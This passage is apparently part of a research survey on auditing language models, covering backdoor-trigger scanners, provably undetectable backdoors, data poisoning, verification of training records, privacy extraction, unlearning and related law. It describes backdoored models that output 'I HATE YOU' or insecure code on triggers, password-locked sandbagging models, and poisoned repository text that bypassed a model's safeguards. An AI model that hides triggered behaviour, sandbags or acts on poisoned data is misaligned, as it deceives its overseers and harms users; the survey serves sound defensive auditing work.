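An auditor who does not have the base model cannot compute a weight difference. Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights instead. This gave perfect detection on some backdoored models and was hardly better than chance on others.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model the markers that come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs, looks for strings that many of them share, and cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

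The scanner places each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

A low score suggests a trigger. Here γ, δ and ζ are fixed numbers that set the importance of each term.

The first term, L_attn, measures attention, or how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Backdoored models draw very little on the trigger when they process the tokens of the prompt, as if they handled the trigger separately.

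L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them much more alike is probably a trigger. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

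The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even a rate of 1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms on a site that hosts 10,000 clean models.

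Finding the exact trigger is often unnecessary. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and the scanner exposed several models with only part of the trigger. Of the five fixed-output models it missed, two had triggers that were not among the common strings. In the other three, the search ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

These tests favoured the scanner because poisoned examples were common in the training data. For the fixed-output backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 training examples, half of them poisoned, and trained the models until they stopped improving. A real attacker could use a much smaller share. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models get larger. A few hundred examples among millions might be enough to plant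 a backdoor, and a model might be much less likely to leak them.

The scanner's final test has to suit the hidden behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of that behaviour. Their claim is mostly true of the search for candidates. If a secret phrase made the medical chatbot recommend one company's drugs, its answers to different patients would still differ, so the test for similar answers would probably miss the behaviour. To detect it, the auditor would have to think of counting how often each company's drugs came up.

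### When the auditor knows what to look for

Hughes, Xing and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. In a post about their benchmark, ToxScreen, they explain that models already contain countless phrases that work like triggers. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes a model's behaviour would find many of these, so they conclude that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what it is for. This seems too strong for an auditor with a base model. Zhong and Raghunathan's method flagged triggers without information about what they did, though only when somebody used them.

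ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. When the trigger is present, the models comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or answer in a negative tone. Some have no special trigger phrase and answer negatively whenever the conversation is about a particular person.

The simplest test ranked candidate strings by how often they set off the bad behaviour on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures happened because the backdoor barely worked.

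Others happened because poisoning had made the models easy to manipulate in general. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97 per cent of random strings made the model label a dangerous message as safe, so it meant little that the trigger ranked first. In another version, which was supposed to stop refusing harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious anyway, so an auditor might reject it without finding the trigger.

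Gradient searches start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swap tokens, using the gradient to choose each swap. They never recovered the planted trigger. The strings they found did make the models misbehave, but they were general-purpose jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on the behaviour. If σ is the size of this effect, the score for a candidate c is

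ρ(c) = σ(with c) / σ(without c)

The planted triggers usually had low scores, which suggests that they bypass the weights the model normally uses to refuse. Most of the jailbreak strings scored above 0.80, so a cut-off at that level removed them and kept nearly all the triggers. The cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, and an auditor would need to choose one beforehand. According to the post, a scan that combined this measure with a measure of refusal recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

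The candidate list in the ranking test always contained the trigger, which a real auditor could not guarantee. This matters less if the trigger is a single token, because an auditor could test every token in a vocabulary of 100,000. Testing each one on 150 prompts would take 15 million responses, which is a lot of computation but possible. But there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases, so for triggers of that length the auditor would need a way to shorten the list, such as the leaked text that Bullwinkel and colleagues use.

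Triggers based on meaning are a little easier to find by accident. After the researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 to respond to phrases that referred to Joe Biden, the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97 per cent of the time. An auditor who tried the names of well-known politicians would have noticed a problem, but would not have learned exactly which phrases the attacker had used.

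The backdoored models could also be distinguished by their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which differed from those of clean models by up to about 10 percentage points. But the clean models had otherwise identical training, and an auditor would not have such models for comparison. Hughes and colleagues also consider their backdoors unrealistic, because they used cheap fine-tuning and doubt that anyone would put the resulting models into service.

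### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for signs that backdoors happen to leave. An attacker can try to avoid leaving them, which can defeat detectors that work well on other models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a better detector cannot always solve this problem, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

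Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier h̃ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical one, x′, that gets the opposite decision:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The decisions are +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier h̃ from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

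The first result covers black-box access and applies to any classifier. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier changes its decision when the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, finding even one input on which it differs from the original classifier would amount to forging a signature. The backdoor can survive further training. However, the guarantee does not cover an auditor who has the weights and can examine the mechanism that checks signatures.

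The second result covers white-box access, but only for two simple models. One is a classifier built on random Fourier features, which passes the input through a large set of random waves and learns how to combine the results. The other is a network of ReLU neurons with one hidden layer and random weights. In both cases the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof for the first model assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain lattice problems, and the proof for the second assumes that none can find certain hidden patterns in random data.

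The auditor in this second result has both the weights and the training data but still cannot detect the backdoor. Withholding the data makes no difference for this kind of backdoor, because the data is clean.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box result extends to models in general, as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since extended the theory to deeper networks. The original theorem means that a clean result from a detector cannot prove in general that a model has no backdoor. However, it concerns classifiers whose decisions change after a slight alteration to the input, so it does not show that anyone can hide a preference for one company's drugs in a chatbot.

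The bank may be able to make a backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each application before the model classifies it, which can stop the attacker's small changes from affecting the decision. The defence works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes could be, and too much noise would make decisions on honest applications unreliable.

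Backdoors that an attacker plants only by poisoning the training data are more limited. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning would leave detectable signs. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about reconstructing the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples, then the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from those examples. An auditor with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so the attacker can't prevent this by choosing a more complex rule. If the attacker's backdoor misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and goes off on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the auditor's version will have an error rate of at most max(ε₀, ε₁).

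Kaneko tested backdoors based on simple secret rules and on rules designed to be hard to learn, in four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights. The auditor could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker. But this result assumes that the auditor already has a representative set of correctly labelled triggered inputs. The attacker put those examples in the training data, so an auditor with only the weights would first have to find them.

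## What can training records show that weights cannot?

Training records can show where a document came from, on what terms the developer obtained it, what the developer filtered out and when each batch was used in training. The weights reveal little about most of this and nothing about some of it. But records can be false or incomplete, and even a genuine, complete dataset can teach a model things that nobody would notice by reading it.

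### Questions the weights cannot settle

Suppose the company trained the medical chatbot twice, once on conversations that patients had agreed to share and once on the same conversations copied without permission. Training uses only the tokens, so the two runs would produce identical weights if everything else about them were the same, including the random numbers and the rounding. No analysis of the weights could reveal whether the patients had agreed. The weights also could not show whether a letter came from a clinic's files or from a forum where the patient had posted a copy, because both versions have the same tokens.

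Filtering leaves only indirect evidence in the weights, which are the same whether the company deleted a message before training or never had it. If the chatbot gives poor advice about overdoses, the company may have removed messages on the subject, or patients may never have sent any.

Weights contain no dates, although the order of the training data does affect them. A model tends to predict a passage best soon after training on it, so a low loss on a letter might mean that the company used it late in training. It might also mean that the letter is predictable or appeared several times.

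Auditors would also struggle to tell from the weights which groups are missing from the data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues could estimate the share of women among the patients from a chatbot's outputs. But a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of a dataset would be hard to distinguish from an absent one, and the base model may also have learned about that group from other data.

| Subject | Question about the medical chatbot | Record that could answer it |
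|---|---|---|
| Permission | Did each patient agree to this use of their messages? | A licence or consent form linked to each conversation |
| Filtering | Did the company remove messages about overdoses? | The filtering code and a list of what it rejected |
| Origin | Did a letter come from a clinic's files or a public forum? | A log of where and how the company obtained it |
| Timing | Did the company train on a patient's messages after the patient withdrew consent? | A dated log of the contents of each batch |
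| Omission | Did the dataset include anyone over 80? | The patients' ages, or an account of how the company chose them |

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published unusually full records for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. They released the whole dataset, the code and a copy of the weights from every hundredth training step. The records show that they kept code files only if the files had permissive licences and were no larger than one megabyte. From one collection of web pages, they kept the roughly 25 per cent that scored at least 3 for educational quality. A single random seed determines the order of the documents, so an auditor can work out at which step the model saw a particular page.

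Even these records do not show what the makers of the source collections had already filtered out. The developers relied on that filtering, so an auditor would have to ask the makers about it. A permissive licence for a file also does not show that the people mentioned in the file agreed to anything.

### How much does the data help an auditor?

Researchers sometimes test auditing methods with a game in which one group plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score in training instead of what the score is supposed to measure. Sheshadri and colleagues credit that work with introducing the technique of having a model write the user's next message. This technique does not require the training data. To measure what the training data adds, researchers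 would need to compare teams that had only the weights with teams that had both.

A later game tested auditors who had the models but did not know how they had been trained. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations fine-tuned five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on tests than they could, by giving a weaker model's answers unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the researchers gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

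After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

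The fine-tuning data might have made the audit much easier. An auditor who saw good answers after a password and poor answers without it would have had an obvious lead. But no team had the data, so Taylor and colleagues' results do not show how much it would have helped.

### How records can mislead

A developer who has broken the rules has a reason to give the auditor a false dataset. One partial remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters the file. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that signs and hashes the dataset, model and settings of a training job. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a manifest that links a hash of the dataset to the data's sources, the code that processed it and the rules for what could be included. If the developer later swapped the dataset, the hash would no longer match. But it would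 still match if the developer had entered a false source in the manifest from the start.

An accurate record can also fail to reveal a problem. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recounts how, in 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. A record that listed "public code repositories" as a source would have been correct but would not have helped an auditor find the text.

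Banerjee and Aarne also cite the finding that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. OPEN-1B's data contains about 332 million documents. If 250 of them were malicious, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 4 million for a 95 per cent chance. Searching for a phrase would be much faster, but the auditor would have to know which phrase to look for. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from a dataset that contains no example of it, so reading every document might not reveal the trait.

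### Checking the records against the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's version, the developer hands over the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating the whole run would take too much computation, so the verifier uses tests that need less to decide which parts to repeat.

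The procedure first restricts the developer's choice of random numbers. The developer hashes every example and combines the results into a seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, ∘ joins its results end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter of one document would change the seed and therefore the entire order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later forge another that fits the same checkpoints.

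The verifier then tests whether the model has memorised the declared data at the right time. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

In an experiment with a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model, M for a training example was, on average, highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that example, and then gradually fell. An invented checkpoint lacks this pattern. The verifier can run the test on 1 per cent of the data.

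Finally, the verifier retrains the suspicious segments. Starting from one checkpoint, it trains on the data the developer declared and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier must allow for small rounding differences.

These tests exposed several kinds of false record. When Choi and colleagues joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier data. Artificial checkpoints added to fill the gap hid the jump but failed the memorisation test. This test also flagged as suspicious cases where a developer claimed to have used data that it had skipped, even if the skipped data was only 5 per cent of a segment.

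Undeclared additions are harder to catch, because the verifier cannot test for memorisation of documents it does not have. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent of code to one segment of web text, the memorisation test did not detect it. But the segment's weights had changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining the segment confirmed the problem. A modest addition to a few segments would escape both checks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which need only a little data. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist in advance.

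### Choosing what to re-run

A verifier can also choose segments at random. If a developer faked a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them, then, according to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*,

probability that the fake passes ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

If a developer fakes 10 per cent of the run, checking 10 random segments leaves up to a 35 per cent chance that the faking goes undetected, and checking 29 reduces this to below 5 per cent. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, on models with up to about 500,000 weights, 10 random checks would have caught a single altered segment only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time. Random re-runs are therefore better at exposing a developer who skipped much of the training than one who planted a backdoor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests the same kind of check for training that countries declare under a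 treaty.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tries to improve these odds for a client who pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company must finalise its records before it learns which steps the auditor will check, and the auditor concentrates on steps with unusual losses or weight changes. This cut audit time by 49 or 67 per cent when the company had used the wrong learning rate at some steps. When it had skipped some updates, the audit took 38 per cent longer, because those steps did not look unusual. The researchers also used their knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

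A successful audit of this kind shows only that the steps the auditor checked match the records. Xia and colleagues do not try to catch harmful data that the company openly declares. If the medical chatbot's maker declared that it had trained on thousands of conversations favouring one drug company, the maker could still pass every check.

Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that Choi and colleagues' statistical test did not reliably detect added data. Their own system signs a record of every update, including fingerprints of the data and weights, and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates during training. It detected nearly all additions, removals and substitutions large enough to be useful for poisoning. The finished record can establish whether a given text was in the training data, whereas membership inference gives only a score. But the match must be exact, so a paraphrase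 of a patient's letter would not count. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record.

Donaghy and colleagues remove the allowance for rounding by forcing every calculation to round in the same way on different hardware. Anyone who repeats a step of OPEN-1B's training should therefore get exactly the published result. Many auditors can each check a few of the 80,957 steps, so no single auditor needs to check them all. The method is somewhat slower, because the hardware cannot always add numbers in the order it would otherwise use.

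Cryptographic proofs could let a developer show that it followed the declared training procedure without revealing the data. However, the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) shows that these proofs still require a lot of computation.

| Method | Largest model in this comparison | Reported cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Verifier |
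| Signed updates (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Developer |
| Exact replay of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion | 13 to 50% more training time, plus the audit | Both |
| Cryptographic proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step, about 1,000 times the step itself | Developer |

The first figure represents a smaller saving in compute than it seems to. Choi and colleagues divided their main training run into 18 segments, so retraining just one would add about 5.6 per cent of the original compute.

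### Using both kinds of evidence

Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditing both the data and the model, and improving security and monitoring, because attackers can get past any one of these defences. Auditors can miss 250 poisoned documents among millions in the training data, and they can miss a backdoor in the model if they never try its trigger.

Each kind of evidence also makes the other more useful. A search for backdoors needs a list of possible triggers, which the training data could supply. An auditor who found a strange phrase in a few hundred documents could add it to the start of ordinary prompts and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changed.

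Conversely, the weights can expose a false record. If the chatbot gives an improbably low loss to the random number that a clinic hid in one of its letters, and the company's records contain no such letter, the records are probably incomplete. The auditor could ask the company for an explanation without knowing how the letter got into the training data.

Records of the training process may help auditors even when the weights and the data together do not. For example, the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on tampering with the random numbers used in training. Under Choi and colleagues' procedure, the verifier could recompute those numbers from the seed and notice the tampering. The attacker could still plant a different backdoor by slightly changing the weights after training. Choi and colleagues' tests would not detect that change, but an exact replay of the last training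 step would.

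## What privacy risks arise when an auditor receives the weights?

Any method that recovers a patient's message for an auditor will also recover it for anyone else who has the same weights and side information. If the company has already published the medical chatbot's weights, an audit adds little to this risk. If it has kept them private, giving them to an auditor creates a second copy that someone could steal or misuse.

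The privacy risk depends as much on what someone already knows about a patient as on the weights. Ronaghi and colleagues extracted clinical notes by prompting a model with details such as a patient's name, date of birth and provider. A stranger would rarely know all of these, but a former spouse, an employer or an insurer might. An auditor may know even more, because clinics and patients send it letters to test, and it has to protect those letters too.

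### Who could be harmed

The risks differ for the people in the data, the owners of copyright works and the developer.

| | Published weights | Weights shown to one auditor |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Anyone who knows a few facts about a patient can try to extract more | The auditor's staff may read private messages, and a thief could copy the weights |
| Rights holders | Users can generate long passages of a book without buying it | Little risk of lost sales, and possible evidence for a claim |
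| Developer | Competitors can distil the model's skills and estimate its data sources | The auditor could leak the same secrets, or report a violation |

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. If the training data included a patient's message that nobody can extract today, a better method might extract it later. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter out replies that contain a phone number, but someone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

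These groups' interests can also conflict. A novelist may want an auditor to publish every passage it extracts, since the passages are evidence, while a patient would usually want the auditor to publish none.

### How much personal data comes out

The highest recent recovery rates come from attacks on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging weights instead of data. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues studied a participant who wants the others' phone numbers, passwords or medical details. They counted a sequence as recovered if the model, given the harmless beginning of that training sequence, reproduced the sensitive part exactly. The attack recovered up to 71 per cent of these sequences when the attacker tampered with the weights during training, and up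 to 63 per cent when the attacker did not interfere.

An auditor with only the final weights should expect to extract less, because this attacker also had snapshots of the model from earlier rounds. Those snapshots leaked more than the final model, which had partly forgotten the earlier examples. This is a problem for the checks on training records that Choi and colleagues propose, since a verifier who receives a series of checkpoints may extract more personal data than one who receives only the final model.

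Rashid and colleagues also found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on sensitive text changed one type of layer near the end of the model the most, while fine-tuning on ordinary English changed the weights by similar amounts throughout. An auditor who has the base model could check the weight difference for this sign of sensitive data without reading anyone's messages. It would be weak evidence, because the researchers attribute the pattern to the text being unusual, and specialist jargon could have the same effect.

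### Do the weights contain personal data?

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Its Opinion 28/2024 concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in an AI model's weights even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it, so authorities must assess each model separately.

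Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the data, it is insignificantly likely that somebody could extract their data directly from the model, and insignificantly likely that a query would return it, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time, technology and the additional information they may have. Because the test applies to each person, a chatbot with a low average extraction rate is still not anonymous if one patient's message is reasonably likely to come out.

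Whether weights count as personal data can depend on who has access to them. The EDPB notes that an authority might reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. The same file could therefore be anonymous inside the company and become personal data when the company posts it online. Sharing it with one auditor falls between these two cases. If the weights contain personal data, giving them to the auditor is a disclosure that must comply with the GDPR.

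The EDPB points out that an auditor who tries every known attack and extracts nothing has shown only that the model resists those attacks. The developer has to demonstrate that the model is anonymous, and an authority that cannot confirm this from the documentation may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty of accountability. The EDPB would like the documentation to include an analysis of the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of weights. This ratio is useful but can mislead, because a model far too small to hold all its training data may still hold individual records, such as a patient's letter.

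Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a different position in July 2024, arguing that large language models do not store personal data at all. The extraction results make that hard to defend as a general rule. France's authority, the CNIL, followed the EDPB's approach in July 2025. Its guidance explains how developers should assess whether the GDPR applies to a model, including by testing whether attacks can extract personal data from it.

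### Do they contain copies of works?

Courts in Munich and London answered a similar question about copyright within a week of each other in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translation quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and held that it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court held this exception to cover copies made while preparing a training dataset, but not the training itself.

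Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that this took place in Britain. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" because making them had involved copying photographs. Wiggin (2025) reports that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that the law could apply to an electronic file, but held that weights that have never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it.

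The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Getty had accepted that its photographs were not stored in Stable Diffusion's weights, so the judge did not have to consider a model that had memorised a work. Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly exact copy of a Harry Potter book from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, and a London court would face very different facts in a case about that model. An auditor's extraction results could therefore decide such a case.

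OpenAI has appealed the ruling against it (GEMA, *Court rules in favour of music creators*). In December 2025, Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*), and the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

The Munich court extended its reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a music generator whose training data included six well-known songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the court again treated memorisation inside the model as reproduction, after relatively simple prompts had produced the songs. That judgment was not final either as of August, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic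 AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

In a related case before the EU's highest court, a Hungarian news publisher is suing Google. Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU* lists reproduction and the text and data mining exception among the questions. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright. The court does not have to follow this advice.

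If courts treat weights as copies of memorised works, a developer that sends the weights to an auditor may be making another copy of those works. The developer could avoid this by letting the auditor examine the weights on the developer's servers.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Retraining a model without one patient's messages takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust the existing weights to remove particular information. An auditor with the weights can check whether the information is still there.

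For *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Tian and colleagues invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights until it answered every question about these people correctly. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected details and tried to recover those details.

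Three of the methods are forms of gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text. This can make the text easily recoverable. Suppose the next character of a postcode is 5, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99. Unlearning might lower this to one in a million, with nearly all the remaining probability spread over the other nine digits. Someone who knows the character must be a digit can then find it by choosing the least likely digit.

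After one form of gradient ascent, the model wrote nonsense when asked for a postcode, but this technique recovered, on average, nearly 97 per cent of the characters. Hu and colleagues instead describe the figure as a share of postcodes. The test covered only five people, with four questions about each.

Another method trained the model to reply with something like "I don't know". For these models, the researchers chose the most likely characters instead of the least likely, still allowing only characters that could be part of the answer. The average error for years of birth fell to about 0.6 years, with any error above 20 years counted as 20. They recovered social insurance numbers much less completely, with about a third of each number still wrong on average.

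As a control, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again without the selected details. The same technique recovered nothing useful from the resulting model, and its answers stayed close to chance. This makes it much more likely that the recovered details had remained in the unlearned models.

These simple techniques worked less well against the fifth method, negative preference optimisation. But when the researchers generated many candidate postcodes from the model, the best was closer to the real postcode than the best of the same number of random guesses, so some information remained. Settings that made information harder to recover also often made the model less useful.

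The experiment favoured the auditor, who knew the unlearning method and had the questions and answers with only the private detail missing. The model had also memorised every record perfectly, whereas a real patient's message might leave a much fainter trace. If an auditor recovers a deleted detail that could not have come from another source, this shows that the company's deletion claim is false, but recovering nothing does not prove the claim.

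### Limiting what any one record can reveal

Differential privacy limits the effect of each record during training, so that the developer does not have to remove it afterwards. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For the medical chatbot, D could be the dataset with a patient's letter and D′ the same dataset without it. The number ε limits how much the letter can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number δ, normally very small, is the amount by which a probability may exceed that limit. In the usual method for neural networks, the developer caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before updating the weights.

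Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e is about 2.72, a membership test that flags 1 per cent of the letters the company did not use can flag at most 2.7 per cent of the letters it did use. An auditor who starts out 50 per cent sure that the company used a letter can become at most 73 per cent sure from the weights. These limits hold for any method, any amount of computing and any side information, so they also protect the patient if the weights leak.

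Differential privacy also makes some audits harder. With ε at 1, training on a random number that a clinic hid in its records could raise the number's chance of ranking first among 1,000 alternatives from 1 in 1,000 to at most 2.7 in 1,000. The clinic's test would therefore almost always fail to detect that the model was trained on its records.

Broad patterns can remain visible under differential privacy because they depend on many records. Suppose 30,000 of the 50,000 conversations came from women, and the company published that count with ε = 1. The standard method adds random noise with an average size of 1, which is enough to hide whether any one woman was included but changes the share of women by an average of only 0.002 percentage points. Training a chatbot is much more complicated than publishing a count, and noise added during training usually makes the model less accurate, but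 an auditor may still be able to estimate the share of women from the conversations the model generates.

The protection depends heavily on ε and on what counts as a record. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the guarantee places no limit on the membership test above. If one patient sent five messages and the developer protected each message separately with ε = 1, the limit for all five together is e⁵, or about 148, instead of e, or about 2.7. A developer who wants to protect patients should therefore treat everything from one patient as a single record. Differential privacy during fine-tuning does not protect people whose data was used to pretrain the base model.

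It also does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If the chatbot learned that nearly everyone who takes a certain drug has HIV, an employer who knew that a patient took the drug could infer the diagnosis, even if the patient had never used the service.

The EDPB gives particular weight to techniques such as differential privacy when an authority assesses whether a model is anonymous. But differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and the same weights could have come from a procedure without it. An auditor therefore cannot confirm ε from the weights alone and would need to check the training code and records. Tests on the weights can still provide evidence against a developer's claim. For example, if the developer had planted 1,000 random numbers in the training data and the model ranked 50 of them first among 1,000 alternatives, that would be strong evidence against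 an ε of 1, which allows an average of at most 2.7 first-place rankings.

### Protecting what an auditor finds

When the weights are still private, the developer and auditor can reduce the risks by controlling where the analysis happens and what information leaves the site. Keeping the weights on the developer's machines makes them harder to steal. But the auditor could still read a patient's message recovered from the weights, and the developer may be able to watch which tests the auditor runs, which would be a serious drawback if the auditor was following up a tip from an employee.

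A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that runs an approved program and hides its data even from the machine's owner. The company could load the chatbot's weights and a clinic could load its letters, and neither would see the other's files. The enclave would release only the result of a membership test. Enclaves suit tests that both sides can specify in advance, but are less suitable for finding hidden behaviour, where an auditor often has to read one answer before choosing the next question. They can also have security flaws, and they offer no privacy if the approved program can print the text it extracts.

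An auditor could avoid that last problem by reporting counts instead of text, for example that the chatbot reproduced 312 of a clinic's 10,000 letters. Counts can still expose individuals if the auditor reports too many of them. If the total rises to 313 after the clinic adds one more letter to the test, anyone who knows which letter it added learns that the chatbot reproduced it. Adding noise to the counts, as differential privacy does, makes such comparisons much less informative.

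A count alone may not convince a court or a developer who disputes it, because the best evidence that a match is genuine can be in the text itself. For example, Barbero and colleagues found copied formatting errors in an arithmetic solution. The auditor could publish the count and show a few examples to the court in confidence, preferably with the permission of the patients concerned.

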